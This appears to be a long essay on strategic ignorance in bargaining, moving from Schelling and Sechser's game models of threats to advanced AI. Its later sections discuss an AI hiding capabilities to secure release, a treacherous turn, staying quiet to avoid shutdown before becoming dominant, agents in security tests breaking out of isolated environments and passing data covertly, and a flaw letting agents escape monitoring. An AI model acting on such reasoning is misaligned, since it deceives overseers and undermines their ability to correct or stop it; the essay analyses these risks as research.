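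Schelling's *Arms and Influence* distinguishes winning a fight from the power to hurt, which is the ability to do damage whether or not one can win or seize what one wants. Suppose the keeper can now block 99 extortionists in 100. With the original stakes, she would do better to learn the combination. But suppose an extortionist who gets through can do 30,000 of damage, and she owns enough for him to demand that much. One gets through in 0.2 per cent of years, and one time in ten he doesn't realise that she can't pay and does the damage anyway. Being unable to pay then saves her 0.002 × (30,000 − 3,000) = 54 a year. After subtracting the 5 she loses in convenience, she gains 49, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary keeper.

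Her dependence averages 0.002 × 30,000 = 60 a year, compared with 54 for the ordinary keeper. By this measure, she is slightly more exposed than before, although she stops far more attackers, so being better guarded doesn't by itself make ignorance less valuable. With these figures, her inability is worth having whenever the harm is above about 2,800 and the extortionist can demand as much as he can threaten.

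Her strength may still help by letting her retaliate. If she would respond by taking everything the extortionist has, which is worth a million to him, he gains by threatening her only if the chance that she refuses by mistake is below 3 per cent. This deters most people, but not someone with nothing to lose. A weak party can also give up its own control. Schelling observes that a person who visibly carries explosives may deter an assault better if he can't stop them from going off.

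Schelling argues that people believe a threat more readily if the threatener can carry it out in small steps, as when a donor answers each small misuse of aid with a small cut. If the threatener has only one enormous punishment, the target may be able to do the forbidden thing little by little. Suppose a small state with one bomb forbids its neighbour to fish beyond a certain line. The neighbour can send boats half a mile past the line, and later another half a mile, because no single step would justify using the bomb. A strong party can advance gradually in this way without being ignorant of anything.

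A state that can win most battles may still lose the war. According to *How David Beats Goliath*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that, over two hundred years, the stronger side won 71.5 per cent of wars in which it was at least ten times as powerful as its opponent. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) discusses the Russo-Japanese War, the recent Afghan war and the war in Ukraine as cases where an outmatched side won or forced a stalemate.

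Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributes the defeats in Vietnam and Algeria to what each side had at stake. The large power wasn't fighting for its survival, so the war competed with its government's other goals for money, soldiers and political attention. According to a Small Wars Journal article summarising Mack, the weaker side usually is fighting for survival. The article also gives Arreguín-Toft's rival explanation, that strong states lose when they choose the wrong strategy for their opponent.

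If Mack is right, low dependence helps cause these defeats, because the large power can tolerate losing and therefore gives up sooner. The defeats raise the question of whether the large power would gain by binding itself to keep fighting, but they don't show that it was easy to threaten.

Suppose a province is worth 10 to a large state and 100 to the small state that holds it, and each side loses 5 for every year of war. The small state would fight for up to 20 years and the large one for up to two, so the large state does best not to start. If it could visibly bind itself to fight for 21 years, the small state would do better to hand over the province at once, and the large state would gain 10. But if the small state didn't believe the commitment and fought on, the large state would lose 105. Because the province is worth so little to the large state, binding itself is worthwhile only if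 the chance of this is below about 9 per cent.

### When the capable party is left with a shared task

A weak party can also gain from being unable to contribute. Schelling points out that a government that can't collect taxes, control its balance of payments or unite to defend itself may receive aid it wouldn't get if it could manage its own resources. His other example is price leadership in an industry with few firms, where the small firms avoid the job of holding prices up and the largest firm has to take it on. Is capability then a disadvantage that the stronger party should try to shed?

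Schelling describes two projects that help show when a stronger party gains from binding itself. Each project costs 3, one party has to carry it out alone, and neither party can pay the other. Each is worth 2 to one party, here called the poor state, and 4 to the other, the rich state.

| | Poor state's gain | Rich state's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rich state carries out both | 4 | 2 |
| Each carries out one | 1 | 5 |
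| Nobody carries out either | 0 | 0 |

If the two states discuss the projects separately, the rich state carries out both, because the poor state would never spend 3 on something worth 2 to it. The rich state does better if it can link the projects and threaten to abandon both unless the poor state carries out one. The poor state then agrees, because it gains 1 by doing so and nothing by refusing. This threat is useless if the poor state visibly can't carry out a project. Its inability therefore leaves it 3 better off and the rich state 3 worse off.

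If the rich state also became unable to carry out the projects, nobody would do them, and it would lose the 2 it gets by doing all the work. The rich state would gain if the poor state became more capable. When the poor state can't carry out a project, its decisions can't affect what the rich state gets from that project. The rich state's dependence is then zero, so by the bound D it can't gain from any inability of its own.

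A capable party is left with the task only if it wants the result enough to bear the whole burden. In another of Schelling's examples, running a scout troop takes one neighbour 10 hours a week and is worth 8 hours to each of two neighbours, so there may be no troop. The parties must also be unable to compensate each other. A drainage ditch that costs 1,000 dollars and is worth 800 to each of two householders will probably get built, because they can split the bill.

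A stronger party can still gain from binding itself if someone equally capable can do the work instead. Suppose a rescue costs 6, is worth 10 to each of two rich states, and either could carry it out. A state that visibly can't afford it, perhaps because its legislature has already spent the year's budget, gets 10, while the other pays for the rescue and gets 4. If both arrange to have no money, there is no rescue and both get nothing. Gilboa and Samet's unlimited player can't gain this way against a machine that never does its share, because he has nobody to pass the work to.

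Weakness can also bring better terms in agreements between states. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* models a government whose own militants, army or firms can break its agreement with a foreign state. The government has to work to make them comply, and can get the foreign state to compensate it for that effort. But it keeps this advantage only while the foreign state needs its help. If the foreign state can easily police the agreement itself, it has less reason to compensate a weak government for trying.

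### Why threats by strong states often fail

Schelling's poor government gains from weakness when a stronger one wants to help it. Weak states also resist threats from strong ones surprisingly often. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 41 per cent of them, and less often when the challenger had a military advantage.

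| Challenger's position | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

Sechser warns that comparisons like these can't replace an analysis that controls for other differences between the cases. Strong states may make demands that weaker ones wouldn't dare to make. Some may want a refusal as an excuse for war, and Sechser chose to keep insincere threats in the data. He also counted a threat as a failure if the challenger then took what it wanted by force, as the United States and its allies did when Iraq refused to leave Kuwait. Kroenig reads the nuclear evidence differently and argues that nuclear superiority helps states in crises, but Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann dispute this.

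Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that strong states' threats can fail because the target fears looking weak. A state that gives in to a threat loses what the challenger demanded and also some of its reputation, which invites more threats. A challenger who understood this could get the target to give in by asking for less or offering something in return. According to Sechser, military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the damage to the target's reputation and offer too little.

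His example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hankö, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a change to the border near Leningrad. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of war, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first asked for, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died.

#### Failing more often and gaining more

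Sechser's later model, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, doesn't require strong states to make mistakes. A challenger demands part of something worth 100, and the target either agrees or fights a war in which the winner takes everything. A target will agree if the demand leaves it at least as much as it expects from war. Some targets are tough, meaning war costs them less, and others are soft. The challenger knows how common each type is but can't tell which one it faces. The figures in this table are illustrative and assume that a third of targets are tough.

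| | Weaker challenger | Stronger challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 50% | 60% |
| What war costs the challenger | 20 | 5 |
| What war costs a tough target | 10 | 15 |
| What war costs a soft target | 20 | 30 |
| Most that a tough target will concede | 60 | 75 |
| Most that a soft target will concede | 70 | 90 |
| Challenger's best demand | 60 | 90 |
| Chance of refusal | 0 | 1 in 3 |
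| Challenger's expected gain | 60 | 78.3 |

The stronger challenger could safely ask for 75, but it does better by asking for 90 and fighting the tough targets, because war does it little harm. Its threats fail more often than the weaker challenger's, but it still gains more. So failed threats alone are not evidence that a strong state would be better off weaker or more tightly bound.

Sechser then adds a possible second dispute. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of happening and the figures stay the same. A soft target now has a reason to refuse a demand for 90 in the first dispute, because if it fights it looks tough, and the challenger will ask for only 75 next time instead of 90. To persuade soft targets to agree, the stronger challenger has to lower its first demand by 0.6 × 15 = 9, to 81. Its expected total over both disputes is 123.3.

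The model implies, though Sechser doesn't draw this conclusion, that a stronger party can benefit from ignorance that would be worthless to a weaker one. If the stronger challenger visibly can't learn from the target's first answer, soft targets gain nothing by pretending to be tough, so they concede 90 each time. The challenger then expects 1.6 × 78.3 = 125.3, a gain of 2 from its ignorance. The weaker challenger would gain nothing from the same ignorance, because it asks every target for 60 and learns nothing from their answers anyway.

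The challenger's gain is small beside the 123.3 it gets anyway, and well below the 35 it loses each time a target refuses a demand for 90. Soft targets are worse off, keeping 16 over the two disputes instead of 25, and war becomes more likely because tough targets fight twice if there are two disputes. States could hardly bind themselves this way, since nobody would believe that a government had forgotten a war. A large retailer might more plausibly show that it keeps no record of what each customer agreed to pay. Customers could then accept a high price once without worrying that the retailer would charge them more later.

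### Promises, and ignorance as reassurance

A target may also refuse a strong challenger because it expects further demands even if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, prefer this explanation to Sechser's. They start from Schelling's remark that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. Greater power makes a challenger's threat easier to believe, but it also makes it harder to believe that the challenger will spare a target that complies.

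In a survey experiment, a nationally representative sample of Americans imagined a dispute with China. The scenarios varied in how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands if they believed both its threats and its assurances. When China was more powerful, they believed its threats more and its assurances less. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable. The respondents were members of the public reacting to an imaginary crisis, so leaders in a real one may behave differently.

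Cebul and colleagues describe one case in which assurances succeeded. Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government, arguably breaking those assurances. The next ruler in his position has less reason to accept one.

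In these cases, the stronger side lacks a way to make a binding promise. Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, needed whenever one party will act later, outside the other's control, and would then gain by cheating. He notes that the law gives corporations both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, because lenders couldn't make it repay.

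Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that she will go to the police. She would gladly promise not to, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that if she has done something that would expose her to blackmail, she might confess it to the kidnapper. If she hasn't, she might do something of the kind in front of him, so that he could punish her for talking.

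Blindfolding the prisoner at the start would have made the promise unnecessary. A prisoner who has never seen the kidnapper or the hiding place can tell the police little, so the kidnapper can release her safely. Similarly, Schelling mentions that two countries that want to promise each other not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless.

Ignorance can also reassure people who are dealing with a much stronger party, though this example isn't from the literature. A trader could keep 100 in a box at a bank, which charges him 10 and gives him security worth 25. The bank knows the combination. If it took the money, he could sue, and with probability *a* the court would make the bank return the 100 and pay a penalty of 50. The bank expects to gain 100 − 150*a* by stealing, so it steals if *a* is below two thirds.

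| | Courts usually control the bank (a = 0.9) | The bank is too powerful to sue (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank knows the combination | He rents the box, and the bank earns 10 | He stays away, and the bank earns 0 |
| Bank visibly doesn't know it | He rents the box, and the bank earns 10 | He rents the box, and the bank earns 10 |

The powerful bank gains 10 by letting the trader set the combination himself, while a bank he could sue gains nothing. Ignorance is worth more to the stronger bank because the trader can't sue it and so has no other reason to trust it. This is an exception to the claim that ignorance loses its value as strength grows. But the bank can't gain more from reassuring him than his business is worth to it, so a bank that didn't want small customers would have no reason to bother, unless their fear of it made them dangerous.

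A stronger party also has a harder time giving this kind of reassurance. If the bank could drill its own box open for 30, it would gain 70, so the trader would be foolish to rely on its not knowing the combination. As the bank becomes more capable, the trader needs more protection from it, but its ignorance protects him less. Apple's encrypted storage may reassure customers in this way, but only because Apple, even with its resources, couldn't easily break the encryption.

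Schelling's alternative is to build trust in small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Whoever gives second may be tempted to cheat. If they divide the gifts into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment. The trader could likewise start by putting 5 in the box. The bank won't steal 5 if it would then lose a fee of 10 every year, so it doesn't need to be ignorant of the combination. This stops working when one theft would bring the bank more than all the fees it could expect later.

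### Other adversaries and later equals

A party that outmatches one adversary may have others, and they can make the weak one matter more. Sechser reports that Stalin thought his army could beat Finland easily but wanted to avoid fighting, because he was preparing for a war in Europe and feared that the United States, Britain or France would intervene. Soldiers he lost in Finland couldn't defend Leningrad against Germany. An estimate of how much Stalin depended on Finland's answer would therefore be too low if it ignored Germany. Sechser's own model leaves out third parties, which he lists as a topic for later research.

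Strong states also bind themselves on behalf of weak ones. Schelling suggests that mutual defence treaties between strong and weak nations are best seen as a way of "surrendering an embarrassing freedom of choice". Suppose a small ally is worth 40 to a strong state, which would have to spend 60 to defend it successfully. Without a treaty, the strong state would rather lose the ally than fight, and an attacker who knows this has no reason to hold back. If the strong state would also lose 30 in reputation by breaking a treaty, it would lose 70 in total by abandoning the ally, so it would fight. An attacker who foresees this stays away, and the strong state keeps the ally without spending anything. The strong state gains from binding itself even though it could defeat the attacker, because the attacker decides whether it has to spend the 60.

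Having many adversaries can also make it easier to refuse a demand without relying on ignorance. Schelling explains that a union that bargains with many employers can stake its reputation on a wage demand, while a company that deals only with that union has no other negotiations to point to. A chain of shops could use the same argument against extortionists. If refusing would cost 300, and paying 100 in one shop would bring the same demand in three others, the chain would refuse because paying would cost it 400 in all. The owner of a single shop would pay. Its size protects the chain only if extortionists know that the chain, and not a frightened clerk, decides whether to pay.

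The many people a strong party deals with can also hold it to its word. If the bank had 20 customers, and all of them would leave if it robbed one, the robbery would gain it 100 once and lose it 200 a year, so they could trust it even if it knew every combination. They couldn't trust it if it could rob all 20 on the same day or hide the theft.

A stronger party may face equally capable adversaries later. The keeper who blocks 99 extortionists in 100 gains 4.86 a year by knowing the combination. Suppose she expects this to last ten years, after which extortionists will be as capable as she is and she will again block only one in ten. Knowing the combination earns her 48.6 over the first ten years and then costs her 7.6 a year. If she can't get rid of that knowledge, her losses will exceed her earlier gains between six and seven years after the change. A strong party that expects future equals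 may therefore have reason to avoid learning some things now, even if nobody can threaten it today.

She can avoid this choice if she can remove her access later. She could learn the combination now, then have the owner change it or fit a time lock when more capable extortionists appear. She would have to do this visibly and before they committed themselves to a threat. This also works only for things she can give up. She can lose her access to a safe within an afternoon, but she can't as easily forget a colleague's home address or how to crack a lock.

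## A highly capable AI facing humans

A keeper who expects no equals for years may do better to learn the combination now. Some researchers expect advanced AI to reason the same way about knowledge in general. They base this on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. An AI that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only digits of pi would both get more of what they wanted by surviving, keeping their goals, acquiring resources and knowing more. A very capable AI that chose to stay ignorant would be an exception to this pattern.

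### What Bostrom says about wanting less knowledge

Bostrom allows for such exceptions in *The Superintelligent Will*. Knowledge may take too much time, effort or storage to acquire and keep, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need its own. Ignorance of certain facts might also be one of an agent's final goals. Finally, strategic commitments, signalling or other agents' preferences about what it knows may give it reasons to remain ignorant. Bostrom adds that all these reasons often apply to humans, and that the last group often matters more to us than simple gains in knowledge.

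Bostrom then describes a special case in which an agent has fairly unbounded goals, so it could always use more of what it wants, and could also become the first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. It would then have a decisive advantage that let it shape the future as it liked. He says that a rational agent in this position would place a very high value on improving its own intelligence and knowledge.

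Bostrom argues that the gains from cognitive enhancement would be enormous and could outweigh the strategic disadvantages even if those disadvantages stayed the same. He doesn't say that the strategic reasons for ignorance shrink as the AI's advantage grows. Suppose greater intelligence is worth a million to an AI, while knowing the combination of one safe is worth 5 but would expose it to threats that reduce its payoff by 20 on average. The AI should accept the intelligence and still avoid learning the combination. So Bostrom's claim about enhancement as a whole doesn't settle whether a dominant AI would want to know any particular fact.

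### The step between the two claims

Connecting Bostrom's remark about humans with his special case requires a further argument. The following version is a reconstruction and shouldn't be attributed to him.

1. If information is free and an agent doesn't value ignorance for its own sake, having the information can hurt the agent only through other parties' reactions.
2. Those reactions can cost the agent at most its dependence on the other parties, D.
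3. An agent's dependence falls as its advantage over the others grows, and is close to zero once the advantage is decisive.
4. The everyday usefulness of knowledge doesn't fall as quickly.
5. So beyond some level of advantage, the agent does better to know things that a weaker agent would do better not to know.

The opening premise fits Bostrom's remark that the usual model of information assumes agents can't see into one another. The limit on the loss that reactions can cause is the bound proved earlier for any game. Bostrom's special case supports the premise about usefulness, at least for agents whose goals are unbounded.

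The premise about falling dependence is the weakest, because an agent can become much more capable while others can still do it great harm. The premise is nearly true by definition once the agent has a "decisive advantage", which comes close to meaning that nobody else's choices matter much, but it also covers the period before then. How far the argument applies to an AI therefore depends on the AI's situation. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes three environments for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities or better. The AGI may be by far the most powerful agent, face a few others powerful enough to worry about, or compete with many equals. None of these describes today's systems, so the table treats today's systems separately and combines the two kinds of competition.

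| Situation | How much ignorance could protect the AI | Whether others could verify it | Who decides what the AI knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's systems | Little against the developer, more against outsiders | The developer partly, outsiders hardly | The developer |
| Several AIs of similar ability | Possibly a great deal | Only if they can inspect one another | Each AI, or its developer |
| One AI that depends on nobody | Almost nothing | It would gain little from proving it | The AI |

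### Today's systems

Events in 2026 showed how much a current model depends on its developer. On 20 September, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company also decided against releasing a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

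On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later ones.

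Developers give something up when they stop or delay a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that no safety incident prompted the pause. An extortionist who can't commit himself to a threat walks away when carrying it out would cost him 50, but developers have shown that they will sometimes stop or delay a model despite the loss to themselves. A model with goals of its own therefore couldn't rely on its developer's reluctance to act.

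Ignorance gives a model little protection against its developer, because the developer can undo it. The developer can train a missing skill into the model, give it a missing document or replace it with another model. The developer also usually doesn't need to threaten the model, because it can change the model directly.

A developer's reaction to what a model can do is closer to the box game, in which the house cancelled when it saw that the player had a tip. OpenAI said it had to balance GPT-6.1 Astra's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Suppose a model had goals that its release would serve, which is far from certain for current systems. With the box game's payoffs, it would get 50 if it were visibly less capable, nothing if it were visibly capable, and 100 if it were secretly capable. Lacking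 the ability would therefore help it, but hiding the ability would help twice as much. Hiding an ability is deception, not strategic ignorance, and this incentive gives developers a reason to check whether a model that does badly on a test could have done better.

#### Ignorance that the developer imposes

Developers already choose what their models can find out. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and lets them practise on stored copies of web pages. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company calling this "the responsible approach". The restriction mainly protects other people from the model, and the model didn't choose it.

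The security tests before the restart suggest that such a restriction is hard to maintain against a capable agent. OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of their isolated environments, and some reached the live internet. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through differences in how quickly a processor fetched stored data, without a network connection or shared file. The agents were like a keeper who could regain the combination more easily than the people who locked it away had believed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses it found.

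A developer can inspect a model's training data, permissions and activity records far more closely than an outsider can. Yet METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations hadn't verified this. To know what a model can't do, an outsider has to trust the developer or an evaluator, and both may be mistaken.

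#### Threats from outsiders

Inability is more useful when an outsider threatens a model that acts for somebody else. In one task, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tells a language model to work only for a user who is being threatened. The model should never give in to threats that are empty, silly or too small to matter, and should always give in to highly effective ones. An agent that follows these instructions and can make payments is like the keeper who knows the combination. If its owner requires a person to approve payments, the agent becomes like the keeper with a time lock, although the extortionist can then threaten that person instead.

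This protection mostly benefits the owner, whose money is at stake. It works less well than a sign on a shop door, because threats to software are cheap to send and, as with ransomware, can be profitable even if very few targets give in. An agent that can't pay will keep receiving threats meant for those that can. It loses little as long as the senders are bluffing, and someone who sends 10,000 threats can rarely afford to carry them all out at a cost of 50 each.

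A model's refusals are also easier to test than a person's. Someone with access to the same model can privately try many wordings of a threat and send only one that works. If each wording had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would find a successful one about 87 per cent of the time. No wording can get money out of an agent that has no means of paying, so for software that anyone can test in this way, inability to pay is a safer defence than an instruction to refuse.

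### Several AIs of similar ability

Ignorance could protect an AI most when it faces equals, because each could badly hurt the others and none could ignore what the others did. They might still share some interests, such as avoiding a damaging fight, and those shared interests make threats and strategic ignorance possible. Bostrom accepts that his thesis is less clear in this case, because the possible existence of other powerful superintelligences complicates the usual reasons for acquiring resources in ways we don't fully understand.

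Researchers have begun to study threats between AI agents, though not superintelligent ones. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one language-model agent tries to get another to approve something. The attacker punished someone or something as a demonstration in 65 per cent of the transcripts that involved coercion, and made a conditional threat in 54 per cent. In 40 per cent it threatened a third party, for example by saying it would report a product manager to the personnel department if the other agent refused or delayed.

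When the second agent refused, it identified the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said in 77 per cent that the threat had no bearing on its assessment. It approved 943 times after a threat, almost always in its first reply or after the attacker had also argued its case, and it never gave the threat as a reason in its approval messages. This is only weak evidence that threats don't work, because a model may leave out its real reasons, and the target in the example stood to lose nothing if somebody else got a bad report. An agent responsible for its owner's money might behave differently. As in the language-model bargaining experiments, the target also had no way to make itself visibly unable to approve.

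#### Being readable can make ignorance useful

If the AIs can read each other's inner workings, this could hurt the one being read, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. An AGI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, much like the defender in Mattsson and colleagues' game. If the AGI can't lie, the attacker infers from its silence that the castle is weak and destroys it, but he leaves a strong castle alone. If everyone knows the AGI can lie, its announcements carry no information and the attacker raids the surrounding fields.

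Suppose the AGI loses 10 if the attacker destroys the castle and 2 if he raids the fields. If it can't lie, it loses 5 on average, and if it can, it loses 2. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AGI might do better if it kept the ability to lie, but strategic ignorance can also reduce the loss. If the AGI visibly doesn't know how strong the castle is and can't find out in time, its silence reveals nothing. The attacker raids the fields, and the AGI again loses only 2, without deceiving anyone. Being readable therefore gives the AGI a reason not to know the castle's strength, although it may need to know it to defend the castle well.

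Giving up knowledge later might also be easier for software than for people. The keeper can't forget how to crack a lock, but Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might be able to swap memories, download skills and change how their minds work. Such an agent could use a piece of knowledge while it had no rivals and delete it when they appeared, so it would lose less than a person would by waiting to become ignorant.

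An agent that can delete knowledge easily can probably restore it easily too. A rival would have to be sure that no backup existed and that the agent couldn't work the fact out again. Greater capability makes this harder to rule out, because a more capable AI can infer the fact from less evidence. An AI could more easily prove that it lacked access to a fact if several independent parties had to approve that access.

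Miller and colleagues suggest that AGIs could show one another their code, or submit it to a program that revealed only their goals. A similar program might certify what an AGI did and didn't know. Miller and colleagues also warn that an AGI might hide something near its code that would later restore its old goals, and other agents would look for such tricks. Those agents would likewise suspect it of hiding knowledge.

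Each AI would decide for itself what to know if it controlled its own training and memory. If companies still controlled the AIs, the companies would decide, and a threat between two AIs might be a dispute between their owners. Competition would also limit the choice. In the most competitive environment that Miller and colleagues consider, an AGI dies if it falls slightly behind its neighbours. It could choose ignorance only where the benefit came quickly, so it couldn't give up useful knowledge to protect itself against a rare threat.

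### One AI that depends on nobody

Once no other party can affect what an AI gets, it doesn't depend on anyone, and ignorance can't protect it from anything. Similarly, Miller and colleagues expect an AGI to change its goals to influence others only if it isn't powerful enough to ignore them. They say an AGI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe probably wouldn't change its goals for this reason. People might still want to verify what such an AI knew, but it would have no strategic reason to help them, and it alone would decide what it learned.

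Bostrom lists reasons why even a superintelligence with no significant rivals, which he calls a singleton, might not develop some technology. It might have made a binding commitment earlier that still held after it had become inconvenient. It might also fear that it would one day break up, and avoid technologies that would help a rebellion or make the break-up worse. The same reasons could apply to some kinds of knowledge. In the second case, the other parties on which the AI depends are its own future parts.

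Distant rivals could matter too. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that dominates the solar system but expects to meet equals from elsewhere in the universe one day. It might treat life on Earth well to show them its goals. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might think it could be in a simulation run by another superintelligence. In both cases, an AI that seems to depend on nobody would still have some chance of depending on others.

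That expected dependence could be large if the AI's goals are unbounded. Miller and colleagues discuss "Pascal's mugging", in which someone threatens an astronomically large harm that he is almost certainly unable to carry out. Suppose he demands 100, the chance that he could do the harm is one in a trillion, and the harm would be 10¹⁵. The expected loss from refusing is 1,000, so an agent that maximises its expected payoff gives in. Even a very strong agent of this kind might gain from being visibly unable to pay. Bostrom's special case assumes fairly unbounded goals. That assumption makes knowledge very valuable to the AI, but it also makes it harder to show that the AI's dependence is negligible.

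On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits might keep AIs dependent on people, but a less intelligent AI is not necessarily more dependent. A slightly superhuman AI with its own power supply and copies in many countries might depend on nobody, while a far more intelligent one in a locked data centre might depend entirely on its operator.

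### Human power to hurt during a transition

An AI that could eventually dominate would first go through a period when people could still shut it down, cut off its electricity or wreck its computers, perhaps even if they would lose a longer struggle. Schelling's distinction between winning a fight and having the power to hurt applies here, and it counts against the premise that an agent's dependence on others falls steadily as it gets stronger.

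An AI may even depend most on people just before it becomes dominant. Suppose that learning something now would bring an AI 10 a month, but people might notice and shut it down, and it would then lose a future worth 1,000. It does better to stay ignorant if the monthly chance of being shut down for learning is above 1 per cent. If its future were worth only 100, the chance would have to be above 10 per cent. The more an AI expects to gain from dominating later, the more it would lose by being shut down first, and the more reason it has not to alarm people.

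An AI could also avoid alarming people through deception, without staying visibly ignorant. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when an AI pretends to share people's aims until it is too powerful for them to stop. The AGI in a story by Miller and colleagues would have liked to do this, but it thought its programmers would probably catch it, so it actually changed its goals. An AI that could learn in secret would likewise prefer that to staying ignorant. People gain from the period when they can still stop an AI only if they can tell a real inability from a hidden ability.

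### If people can read an AI's workings

A readable AI can't know things secretly, so others can react to everything it learns. It can also prove its ignorance more easily. If extortionists never misread the ordinary keeper, for example, her ignorance would be worth 13 a year instead of 7.6. Both effects strengthen the case for strategic ignorance among AIs that still depend on others, but they don't matter to an AI that depends on nobody.

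A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model and search for what it knows without having to threaten it. A secret that the model had never learned would stay safe, which is a reason to keep secrets out of its training data. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved the training of its sensitive models to isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. This protects against brute force, however the model would respond to threats.

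An agent whose program others can read may also give up resources to stay ignorant when nobody is threatening it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia who wants only paperclips. Predictors have read her program and know whether she will later give them one paperclip. If she will, they have already set aside 100 for her. Before she chooses, she can give up 90 to avoid hearing their prediction.

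If she hears the prediction, giving up the paperclip can no longer do her any good, so she won't do it. The predictors knew this and set nothing aside, so she ends up with nothing. If she gives up 90 to stay ignorant, she takes her own choice as evidence about the prediction and gives up the paperclip too, ending up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. But if she could make a plan and keep to it, she would hear the prediction, give up the paperclip anyway and end up with 99. Ignorance gains her 9 only because she can't keep to the plan. A firm policy of refusing threats could give the same protection against extortion without any ignorance.

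### Doubts about instrumental convergence

Gallow also calls the thesis with which the argument began "mostly false". He distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, he writes, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. An AI that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk quickly would waste time by improving its own mind first.

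To make the thesis precise, he supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to favour either. With three or more acts, he finds that, under some further assumptions, the agent leans towards those that leave less to chance. He also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's desires. He finds no such bias towards acquiring resources or improving one's mind. He thinks improving one's mind, if anything, leaves more to chance, since an agent can't predict what it will choose afterwards.

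His results weaken the premise that knowledge stays useful. If a fact has no everyday use to an AI, even a small dependence on others can be a reason not to learn it. The keeper who blocks 99 extortionists in 100 should learn the combination only because it is useful in her ordinary business, and without that use she would have a slight reason not to learn it.

On the other hand, the bias towards more choices gives some support to the idea that agents would seek free information. In the box game, a player who hears the tip has four plans to choose from, and one who doesn't has two. Suppose Gallow's random agent faces this choice, with its desires about every possible outcome drawn independently from the same normal distribution. It would choose to hear the tip about 58 per cent of the time, by a calculation that isn't Gallow's. This falls far short of supporting the confident prediction that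 almost any intelligent agent would seek knowledge.

Real AIs probably won't have random desires. Gallow acknowledges this when he sets aside the possibility that training an AI for a task makes it want to perform that task. Developers mostly train models for tasks in which knowledge is useful. The reconstruction is also a weaker thesis than instrumental convergence, under which most AIs would seek knowledge. It implies only that if a fact is useful to an AI, fear of people's reactions gives the AI less reason to avoid learning it once those people can do it less harm.

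### Changing goals to resist blackmail

Miller and colleagues propose a different defence against blackmail. An AGI could publicly change its goals so that it hated giving in. Blackmailers who saw the change would leave it alone even if they could carry out their threats, and the AGI could keep all its knowledge. Bostrom likewise allows that an agent might make keeping its past commitments a final goal and let others check this.

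If an AGI can change itself to resist blackmail, a defence based on ignorance loses much of its appeal, possibly even among equals, where ignorance seemed most useful. But the change, like ignorance, protects the AGI only if opponents can see it. The AGI also has to decide what counts as blackmail, which Miller and colleagues think is difficult. When two parties are dividing 100 dollars, an opponent who won't accept less than 80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one who asks for 50 seems reasonable. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays isn't a blackmailer. An AGI that defined blackmail too broadly might refuse to bribe an enemy whose help it needed.

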